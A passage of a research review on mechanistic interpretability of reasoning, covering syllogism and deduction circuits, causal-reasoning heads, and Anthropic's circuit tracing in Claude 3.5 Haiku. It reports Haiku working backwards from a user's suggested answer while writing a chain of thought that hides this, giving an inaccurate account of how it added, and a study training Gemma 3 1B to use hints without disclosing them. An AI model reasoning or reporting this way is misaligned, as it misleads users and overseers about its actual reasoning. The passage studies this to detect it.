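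Syllogisms written with real words also involve beliefs about the world. Kim and colleagues wrote some with true premises ("All men are humans. All humans are mortal") and some with false premises ("All pilots are people. All people are blond"). Ablating the circuit hurt performance on both kinds. Keeping only the circuit's heads restored most of the performance when the premises were true but not when they were false, so the model must also use other heads when the conclusion is hard to believe.

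They then changed only the subject, for example "men", which has no logical bearing on the choice between "mortal" and "humans". On average, this did not change the logit difference with letters but lowered it by 0.66 with words, although the effect with words varied widely between prompts (±1.27).

### The syllogism mechanism in other models

Head 11.10 seems to have counterparts in GPT-2 small, large and XL. GPT-2 small only partly fits the pattern, because some of its patching effects were reversed, which is consistent with its low accuracy. In the larger versions, more heads contributed and the pattern was harder to read. Kim and colleagues suspect that world knowledge interferes more as models grow, since GPT-2 XL did worse on letters but better on words.

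They also tested a version of GPT-2 medium that others had fine-tuned on argumentative texts. Its patching results were nearly indistinguishable from the original model's, so in this case even the components appear to have stayed the same after further training.

In other families, accuracy and mechanism are only loosely related:

| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises | Suppression of the middle term |
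|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 19% | 2% | 2% | Erratic |
| Pythia 160M | 0% | 12% | 21% | Erratic |
| Pythia 410M | 99% | 40% | 51% | Like GPT-2 medium |
| Pythia 1B | 30% | 31% | 43% | Like GPT-2 medium |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 81% | 70% | Like GPT-2 medium |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 96% | 90% | At the last token |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 99% | 90% | At the last token |

The two models with erratic patterns fail at the task. But Pythia 1B shows the same pattern as GPT-2 medium and still does worse than a coin toss. In the Qwen models, the suppressing head fills the same role but acts at the end of the prompt instead of at the C.

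The evidence for these models is weaker than for GPT-2 medium. Kim and colleagues chose each model's suppression head by hand, based on its patching score and position, and do not report testing whether those heads are sufficient. Among hundreds of heads, a search for one that lowers B's score may well find one even if the model solves the task another way. None of the models has more than about 1.5 billion parameters.

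### Heads for separate steps of written deduction

Circuit analysis of a chain of thought is difficult because two runs of the model can produce texts of different lengths. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) avoids this problem with a fixed template, which gives every part of a reasoning step a known place in the text. Each prompt contains several worked examples, then a list of facts and rules ("If L then N") and a question about whether some letter is true. At each step, the model lists the known facts, picks one or two of them, names a rule and writes down the new fact.

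First they measured how much probability four models gave to each token of a correct solution. The models gave high probability to most tokens, including brackets and newly derived facts. The tokens with lower probability were mostly those where the model had to pick a fact, decide whether to stop picking facts, or pick a rule to apply.

For each kind of choice, Nguyen and colleagues made pairs of equal-length prompts with different correct choices. In one pair, "If L then N" is Rule 3 in the clean prompt and Rule 2 in the corrupted one, so the correct token changes from 3 to 2. They gave the model each prompt's correct solution up to the choice, which keeps the positions aligned. They then patched heads at the altered words to find those that read the information, and just before the choice to find those that help make it.

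They did this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3 4B, 8B and 30B-A3B, and phi-4. About 3 percent of heads (30 of 1,024 in Llama) restored nearly all of the logit difference for choosing a fact or a rule, and about 60 to 85 percent of the difference for stopping. In Llama, a single head restored more than 30 percent of the difference for choosing a rule. The reading heads, which were in earlier layers, had less effect, probably because several of them read the same information.

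The top heads also stayed fairly stable when Nguyen and colleagues used two templates in more ordinary English. For every role they examined in Llama, at least three of the top five heads stayed the same, as they did for seven in ten roles in Qwen3-8B. The English templates keep the same sequence of steps, so it is unclear whether these heads serve the same functions when a model reasons freely.

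The knockouts set to zero the top five reading heads and the top five deciding heads for a given choice, or the top eight of each in phi-4. That is about 1 percent of a model's heads for one choice and about 3 percent for all three choices. The table shows the share of steps that were still correct. Without knockouts, Qwen3-8B gets about 65 percent of steps right and Llama about 50 percent.

| Model | Rule heads off | Fact heads off | Stopping heads off | All three off | Output still in the template, all three off |
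|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1% | 25.4% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% | 42.3% | 32.6% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 15.5% | 6.2% | 0.3% | 100% |
| phi-4 | 8.4% | 36.3% | 60.5% | 0.0% | 100% |

Ablating random heads, even from the same layers, did far less damage. On two existing tests of deduction, ProntoQA and ProofWriter, ablating all three groups reduced accuracy to about chance or below.

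The effect on general knowledge questions from MMLU varied by model. In Qwen3-8B and phi-4, turning off the heads for one choice did about as much harm as turning off random heads. In Llama and Qwen3-4B, it did more harm than that, especially for the rule heads. Turning off all three groups lowered MMLU scores further, but much less than it lowered deduction scores. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the heads are particularly important for deduction but not exclusive to it.

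Their examples of errors suggest that the heads may do something more basic than deduction, such as copying words from the prompt. A model that can't copy words correctly will fail at deduction even if it can handle the logic. ProntoQA uses invented words, as in "Rex is a jompus". With all three groups of heads off, phi-4 applied a rule about "numpuses" to Rex, who wasn't known to be one, and wrote "pmpus" and "lmpus", which don't appear in the prompt. Llama scored zero because it repeated itself until it ran out of space.

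MMLU is a weak control for this, because answering a multiple-choice question requires little copying from a long list. Having the model write out Rule 7 in the same format, without any deduction, would be more informative. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that part of the damage may come from setting heads to zero. They also didn't examine MLPs.

### Changing the inference and nothing else

The two prompts must differ only in the inference for patching to find the components behind it. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies patching to computer code, repeats Heimersheim and Nanda's warning that patching shows a causal contribution under one setup but doesn't fully explain the model's algorithm.

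With letters, one can get close to the ideal:

- All A are B. All B are C. All D are E. Therefore, all A are
- All A are B. All D are C. All B are E. Therefore, all A are

The conclusion changes from C to E. Both prompts contain the same letters the same number of times, and C and E keep their positions. A head that copies the last letter favours E in both prompts, and a head that lowers the score of repeated letters lowers B's score in both. Only a component that connects B with its own premise can favour the right answer in both prompts.

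The corruption that Kim and colleagues used to link the premises is less strict. Replacing the second B with D breaks the inference but also removes a repetition, so it would probably identify a head that responds to repetition. The stricter pair would show whether GPT-2 medium can do more than respond to repetition, because making B less likely doesn't help it choose between C and E.

Formal logic also allows clean contrasts. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes flipping the truth value of one fact to switch the correct answer between "True" and "False".

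An everyday causal pair is much harder to control. This one uses prompts that Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave to people and models:

- The soup is on the stove. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets (warmer)
- The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets (colder)

Changing "stove" to "table" changes whether the heat reaches the soup. It also removes one of two mentions of the stove, and with it some of the association with heat. Patching between these prompts would pick out heads that respond to any of these differences. A better pair would mention both places, as in "The soup is on the stove and the bread is on the table", and swap "soup" and "bread". Both prompts would then contain the same words, though soup would still go with stoves more naturally than bread does.

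People may not even agree on the answer. When asked about coffee on the table, 79 percent of people said it gets colder, but fewer than 1 percent said so when the coffee was replaced by stew. By the researchers' standard, the two prompts require the same inference, so the change of noun should not have affected the answer.

### Everyday cause and effect inside larger models

No published study appears to have repeated the "because" and "so" experiment of Lee and colleagues on a larger model.

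Studdiford and Lupyan come closest, with 433 prompts about everyday situations. People got 71 percent right. Google's gemma-4-12b, the model whose answers best matched people's, got 61 percent right and tended to do worse on the same kinds of prompts as people did. To study its internals, they made two sets of variations. The first changes the relation, and with it the right answer, so "The painting is North of Ali" becomes "The painting is South of Ali". The second changes only a detail that should be irrelevant, such as replacing "painting" with "mountain". With three variations of each kind per prompt, they had 2,730 pairs.

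They patched each attention head with its activity on both kinds of variation and ranked the heads by the difference between the two effects. Heads at one end of the ranking were sensitive to content, while those at the other end were sensitive to the relation and tended to be in later layers. They then set increasing numbers of heads to zero.

Ablating the content heads made the model's answers diverge from people's much faster than ablating random heads did. Ablating the relation heads had less effect than ablating random ones. The result was similar across 15 models when estimated with logit attribution, a faster method. Losing the content heads also reduced accuracy more, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday causal reasoning, in people and in models, relies heavily on pattern matching.

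This design is better than a single contrast because it measures how much a head responds to irrelevant changes. But the conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. A head that carries both the noun and the relation scores high on both measures, so it may fall into neither group, and such heads could perform much of the computation. Ablating relation heads could have a small effect because other heads took over, as backup heads do in GPT-2 small. The main outcome also measures resemblance to people, including their mistakes, so heads that produce human-like mistakes count as important.

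Only four of the eleven prompt categories test whether an action changes an object's state or position. The others are mostly about directions and relative positions, such as whether Chicago is still north of someone who has turned around. Studdiford and Lupyan didn't trace connections between heads or test whether any set of them is sufficient, so they haven't identified a circuit for causal reasoning.

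### Interventions in a causal diagram

Another way to get clean contrasts is to train a model on artificial data whose causes are known exactly. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, used a regression task in which a model predicts how an outcome would have differed if the input had changed. The model must infer the random noise in the original example and apply it to the changed one. Transformers learned to do this, and attention, depth and varied training data mattered most.

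*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) tested whether models can distinguish correlation from the effect of an intervention. For example, people who take a medicine may be sicker than people who don't, even if the medicine helps, because illness makes them take it. Xun generated artificial worlds with this structure, where a hidden cause makes X and Y negatively correlated although raising X raises Y. The prompt lists records from one world, and the model must predict Y if someone sets X to a given value.

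Xun trained separate models of 25 million parameters on records of interventions, observations, or a mixture of both, and tested each on 50 worlds. The model trained only on interventions got the direction of the effect right in 41 worlds and reversed it in 4, about as many reversals as sampling noise would produce. The model trained only on observations got 7 right and reversed 29. The model trained on the mixture got 18 right and reversed 19, and its predictions in the remaining worlds barely depended on X.

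The model trained on the mixture had still learned to use interventions. When Xun deleted the observations from its prompts, the model's average predicted effect rose from −0.09 to 0.56 times the true effect. Even replacing the numbers in the observations with zeros raised the number of worlds the model got right from 16 to 25 out of 33.

Xun also used these zeroed prompts for patching, copying activity from the run with zeros into the run with real observations, at the positions of those records. In layers 2 and 3 of the model's eight, this restored nearly the whole effect, but no small group of heads accounted for it.

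The large effect in early layers is to be expected, because patching every position of the records near the input is almost the same as changing the input. The small effect in the final layer is more informative, because it implies that information from the records has already moved to other positions by then. How the model computes the direction of an effect remains unknown.

Xun also trained models with 0.93 billion parameters. The one trained on mixed records again reversed the effect more often than the one trained only on interventions, in 14 of 44 worlds compared with 3 of 50. But both were right in less than a third of worlds, and the worlds where the larger model reversed the effect bore little relation to those where the smaller one did. Two small models that differed only in their random starting point agreed closely on which worlds they reversed the effect in. The patching results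 come from the small models, so nobody has checked whether the larger one takes in the observations at a similar depth.

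## Tracing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Most studies of larger models have measured the effects of whole attention heads or MLPs, which shows where a computation happens but little about what each step computes. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that splits the computation into much smaller pieces, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model it had released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses it to examine how Haiku recalls facts, adds numbers and writes short chains of thought.

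### Why heads and neurons are poor units

An attention head in a large model does many unrelated jobs, depending on the text. This happens even in GPT-2 small, where head 8.8 carries start years in one task and is among the influential heads for "because" sentences in another.

Neurons are smaller, but many also respond to a mixture of unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. For example, a model with four neurons could represent six concepts, each with a different pair of neurons. Each neuron would then respond to three concepts, so its activity alone would not show which one was present. This works as long as few concepts are active at once.

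Ameisen and colleagues therefore use features in place of neurons. They find them with a cross-layer transcoder, a trained replacement for all the model's MLPs together. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

$$a^{l} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\, x^{l}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{l} = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}\, a^{l'}$$

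Here $x^l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$, $a^l$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^l$ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. The transcoder learns the matrices $W$. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training reduces the difference between $\hat{y}^l$ and the MLP's actual output while penalising active features, so nearly all features are zero on any one token.

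The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes a much smaller transcoder for GPT-2 small, with 49,152 features per layer, 16 times the number of neurons in each MLP. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages where it is most active and looking at which tokens it makes more likely.

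### From a transcoder to an attribution graph

Replacing a model's MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". By itself it is a rough copy, because small errors in one layer grow in the next. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement's top next token matched the original's on 50 percent of prompts, in a set that left out tokens the original was very sure of. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt they study:

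1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record where every head attends and how much the model rescales its vectors before each layer, and keep both fixed from then on.
2. Replace the MLPs with features, and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activity.
3. Compute the direct effect of every active feature on every later one and on the output.
4. Prune the resulting graph to the parts with the most influence on the output.
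5. Group similar features by hand.
6. Change the activity of a group in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

After step 2, the corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the mechanism is right.

Fixing the attention makes step 3 simple, because the direct effects become linear. If a source feature $s$ has activity $a_s$, its effect on a target feature $t$ is

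$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt and $h_t$ is the target's total input. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" gets input from a Texas feature with activity 4 and weight 0.5, a capital-city feature with activity 3 and weight 0.4, and an error term that contributes −0.3. Its total input is 2.0 + 1.2 − 0.3 = 2.9, and one can read off that Texas contributed the most.

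Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes while lowering the share of behaviour explained by about a fifth. The grouping in step 5 relies partly on judgement, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method to replace it.

Step 6 tests the graph, but the method guarantees some of the agreement. The researchers hold MLP outputs fixed over a range of layers while they change a feature, so direct effects within that range must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues consider the effect on the model's actual output the most important check. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect, which makes it easier to confirm that a feature matters.

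### Recalling a state on the way to its capital

Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" in a single forward pass. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested the middle step by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced this answer, so the test is good evidence that the model uses the state to find the capital. The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

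A forward pass can also prepare for words that come much later. When Haiku writes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", features for "rabbit" are already active at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at this point in 25 poems, and the second line ended with the chosen word 70 percent of the time. They found features for an upcoming rhyme word in only about half the poems they examined. The others may have involved no planning, or the transcoder may lack the relevant features.

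### Adding 36 and 59

Two-digit addition is unusually easy to study because there are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so researchers can plot exactly which pairs activate each feature. For "36+59=", the graph has separate paths for the rough size of the answer and for its last digit.

On the first path, features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. On the second path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding those two digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Later features combine the two results and raise the score of 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92. Another path, of intermediate precision, helps narrow the range.

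Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle of each path lookup table features, since they work like entries in a memorised addition table. They also explain why the model needs them. Suppose one feature could detect directly that two digits add up to 5. Its total input $f(x, y)$ is a contribution from the first digit plus a contribution from the second, so

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

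If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above zero. At least one term on the right must be too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. An intermediate step that recognises particular pairs of digits avoids this problem. It could also plausibly explain how a component can respond to a sum's last digit before the model has computed the sum.

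The interventions support the division into paths. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path weakened, the rough-size path stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98, which has the last digit that adding 9 to itself would give. Suppressing the "ends in 9" features did not follow the same pattern. Haiku answered 91, although adding 6 to itself would give a last digit of 2. The two paths are therefore largely separate, but nobody can yet predict exactly what happens when one of them is disrupted.

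These paths resemble the "bag of heuristics" in Llama3-8B, arranged in successive stages. Haiku also uses the feature for adding 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems, such as in a list of references where it has to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year, 1995, is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. Finding the same feature in use in such different texts is stronger evidence of a general mechanism than finding it in many sums with the same format.

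Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same features as before, which do not add this way. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and to do addition by a separate process.

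The explanation came after the answer, so it could not have helped produce that answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, so it is more important to know whether the written steps describe the model's calculation.

### Three short chains of thought

Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases in which Haiku wrote out its work on a mathematics problem. For each case, they graphed the computation behind the token in which the model states an intermediate result.

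| Calculation | What Haiku wrote | What the graph shows |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of 0.64 | The right value | Features that compute the square root of 64 |
| The cosine of 23423 | A value, supposedly from a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
| The cosine of 23423, when the user has suggested a final answer of 4 | 0.8, which it then multiplied by 5 | 4 divided by 5 |

The text describes what the model did in the first case, but it can't in the second because Haiku had no calculator. Lindsey and colleagues think the model guessed, though they acknowledge that it may have done some calculation that the graph doesn't show. Because the method is incomplete, not finding a calculation is weak evidence that the model didn't do one.

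The third case is the best supported because the graph shows a specific computation that differs from the one the model wrote out. Features for the suggested answer 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 feed into features for 0.8, so the model worked backwards to a value that would give the user's answer. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the chain of thought consistently ended at the new one. In the square-root problem, changing the suggestion did not affect the final answer, although the model sometimes wrote that it was having second thoughts.

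A reader could easily have missed the problem, because the cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.76 and 0.8 looks like a reasonable approximation. Only the features, or the effect of changing the suggestion, show where the 0.8 came from.

The graph doesn't show why the model attended to the suggestion. Lindsey and colleagues also chose these prompts with a good idea of what they would find, so the cases don't show how well the method would detect such reasoning in a chain of thought that didn't look suspicious.

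In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar deliberately produced similar behaviour with reinforcement learning. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to use hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. The trained model scored 98 percent with hints and 38 percent without, and its written reasoning was plausible but never referred to the hints. Singhal and Kumar then used transcoders trained on the original model to look for unusual activity in the new one. Such a model gives researchers many examples of written reasoning that they already know is misleading.

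### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases they say they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. The cases therefore show that Haiku sometimes reasons in two steps or works backwards from a hint, but not how often it does so.

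One reason tracing can fail is that the features don't reproduce everything the MLPs do. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent, so roughly a fifth of the variation in the MLPs' output was missing. The error terms supply the missing part, but nobody can interpret them. When a request for malicious software used scrambled spelling, error terms made up nearly all of the graph at the scrambled words, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why Haiku refused.

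Predictions about interventions also become less accurate in layers further from the change. One layer after a change, the corrected replacement model and the original respond in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grow with each layer. Claims that one feature affects another nearby are therefore safer than claims about a long chain of features.

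Each graph also covers only one token of one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced researcher usually gets an overall picture of a graph within one or two hours. At one hour per token, analyzing an average chain of thought from Bogdan and colleagues' collection (about 4,200 tokens) would take about two years of full-time work.

Comparing graphs from different prompts is difficult because features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active in all of them. They also tried to read connections directly from the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt. This worked well for addition, where they could restrict the search to features active on sums. Elsewhere, many of the strongest connections had no effect because they linked features that are never active together.

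### Explaining where the heads attend

Fixed attention is a serious limitation when a task depends mainly on finding the right place in the text. Given a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later stops at "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The original graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the heads attended there. The graph therefore omits the whole mechanism of an induction head, which researchers had already worked out in much smaller models using other methods.

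Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part in July 2025. If the vector at each position is approximately a sum of features, one can split the score for how well a query matches a key into contributions from pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k \;\approx\; \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, b_j \; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j$$

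Here $x_q$ is the vector at the position the head attends from, and $x_k$ is the vector at the position it attends to. The features have directions $v$ and activities $a$ and $b$, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's matrix for comparing positions. The full formula also has error and constant terms. Kamath and colleagues also compute how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, so they know which heads to explain.

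In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads respond to a match between features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed this feature at "Sally", only in the computation of where these heads attend, Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead. This required intervening on roughly 3 to 10 percent of heads. Fewer than half as many were needed when the researchers held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, which suggests that self-repair also occurs in Haiku.

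They also studied multiple-choice questions, as Lieberum and colleagues had in Chinchilla. In Haiku, the attention heads that fetch the answer's letter respond to "correct answer" features on the text of the right option. Moving these features to another option changed the model's answer. Both models therefore find the letter by first marking the right answer, though error terms kept them from seeing how Haiku determines which answer is right.

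Asked yes-or-no questions, Haiku agrees that a banana is yellow and denies that it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another group does so when they don't. They found no clear evidence that Haiku first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the colour in the question. When the researchers made the features at "yellow" resemble those for red, only in the input to these heads, the answer changed from yes to no. The same heads appear to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, again with no clear sign that the model had worked out the sum. A model may therefore check a statement by a different mechanism from the one it would use to produce the answer.

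The new method has two limitations. It doesn't use transcoders, so the effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt under study. It also explains the attention score for one position at a time, but how much attention a position receives depends on its score relative to those of all the other positions.

### Whether a transcoder copies the mechanism

A transcoder could reproduce an MLP's output using a different computation from the MLP's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a minimal example, in which the original model computes the absolute value of each number in a list. This takes two simple components per number, one for positive values and one for negative. A transcoder trained on random lists finds these components.

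Olah then changed the training data so that about 5 percent of it was a single list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed an extra feature that recognises this list and outputs the whole answer at once, though the original has no such component. The penalty on active features favours this because the transcoder can handle the list with one feature instead of three. A researcher who trusted the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the original had memorised the list.

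As a partial remedy, Olah suggests training the transcoder to match both the MLP's output and how that output responds to small changes in the input. This removed the false feature in the toy model, though other features remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as very preliminary.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a problem for the study of reasoning. In a toy model of Boolean logic with a known circuit, the transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. It can do this easily because its features in early layers can write directly to late ones. Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar in a comparison of Croatia and Denmark. A graph with a separate transcoder for each layer had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer.

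This tendency would hide intermediate steps rather than invent them, so it gives little reason to doubt the Texas step between Dallas and Austin, which also passed the swap test. The direct connection from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because the transcoder might add that kind of shortcut.

### Circuits made of neurons after all

One way to avoid unfaithful transcoders is to trace circuits through the model's neurons instead. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), from the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Earlier comparisons often measured an MLP's output, which mixes its neurons together. When Arora and colleagues measured the neurons directly, their circuits in Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller. They then switched to a more accurate way of estimating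 each neuron's effect from gradients, which needs only one backward pass.

On subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful. It was also nearly complete, since ablating it did almost as much damage as ablating every neuron. The circuit performed about as well as circuits made of trained features, and it needed no training. The attention heads remained intact during these tests, so the result covers only the MLPs' contribution.

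Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas question on the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for conversation. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into the same six groups as in Haiku, including Dallas, Texas and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Across 50 questions of this kind, changing a single neuron in layer 23 usually made the model name the state instead of its capital.

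This is some of the best evidence that two large models from different companies share an algorithm, because the methods differ as well as the models. Its weakness is that the researchers knew which groups they were looking for and chose 23 of 257 neurons by hand. With that much choice, one could probably fit other accounts too. But hand-picking the neurons doesn't explain why the interventions changed the answers in the expected way for five of the six groups.

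Neurons can be useful in circuit analysis without each having a single meaning, since the same neuron can matter for different reasons on different prompts. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Training a model to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models to be easier to interpret, rather than analyzing an ordinary model. They trained the models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

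Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. An early MLP has one neuron that detects any opening quotation mark and another that distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the information from the second neuron. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

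A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the brackets are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Predicting a new error is a harder test than explaining behaviour already seen. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they use a similar algorithm.

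*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers* goes down to single weights.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that one can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce or fully explain a leading model. They suggest using it to build a series of understandable models, perhaps up to the level of GPT-3 (OpenAI's large 2020 model), to show researchers what patterns to look for in stronger models.

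They also trained "bridges" that translate activity between a sparse model and an existing ordinary one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers.

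### Newer Claude models

Claude 3.5 Haiku lacks the thinking mode that newer models use to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Anthropic later published much less detailed work on a successor, Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May (2026) examines which of several similar features affects an answer. Two features in Haiku 4.5 are active when the model answers that grass is green, and both seem to represent the colour. Suppressing one changes the answer to red, while suppressing the other does not change it. This is because the first connects to later features for naming colours, and the second to later features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

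They then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.7, ten groups of similar features and asked it to rank them by their effect on the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.446 with the standard descriptions and 0.355 when it also saw the connections. So the connections help, but they are still a poor guide to a feature's effect.

To handle long transcripts, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June (2026) averages a model's activity over a whole turn of conversation and looks for features in the average. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, chose the resulting descriptions over token-by-token ones 77 percent of the time, though they were worse at distinguishing one turn from another (74 percent against 95). The experiment used Qwen-2.5-7B rather than a Claude model, and it identifies features but not the connections between them that would make a circuit.

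In July 2026, according to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic reported that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Neither this work nor the May and June updates trace a circuit through a long chain of thought, so they leave open whether a newer Claude model working through a sum in thinking mode still uses the paths that Haiku 3.5 uses for 36 + 59.

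## Checking written steps through their attribution graphs

Reading an attribution graph by hand for every step of thousands of solutions would take too long. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) instead used a program to examine whether the graphs of wrong steps differ measurably from those of correct ones.

### One graph for each written step

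Zhao and colleagues used the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, which writes out its steps when asked but isn't a reasoning model. They chose a non-reasoning model because reasoning models search and backtrack, which can make a single step hard to isolate.

A transcoder trained for each layer replaced that layer's MLP. Each transcoder had 131,072 features, at most 128 of them active on any token. The model worked through Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations, and word problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions. A larger Llama model judged whether each step was right, and for the Boolean and arithmetic expressions, a program's result also had to match that judgment.

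When people checked a sample of the expressions, most of their disagreements with the judge concerned steps that came after a first mistake. If a model has wrongly written 7 × 14 = 98, the next step, 98 + 7 = 105, adds correctly but can't lead to the right answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore discarded everything after the first wrong step. They processed the remaining steps as follows:

1. Go to the last token of the step and trace which features influenced the model's prediction of the next token.
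2. Keep the parts of the graph that account for about 80 percent of the influence.
3. Summarise the graph as a fixed list of numbers.
4. Train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step is wrong.

The numbers describe three aspects of the graph:

- **The graph as a whole:** how many features are active, and how sure the model is of its next token.
- **The features:** how active and influential they are, which layers they are in, and how much influence comes from error terms.
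- **The connections:** how densely the features connect, whether a few act as hubs, and how short the shortest path is from the input to the output.

None of these numbers depends on what a feature represents, so the classifier can learn, for example, that wrong steps tend to have more active features, but not that a feature for addition is missing.

### How well the graphs reveal errors

The main measure is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50 percent.

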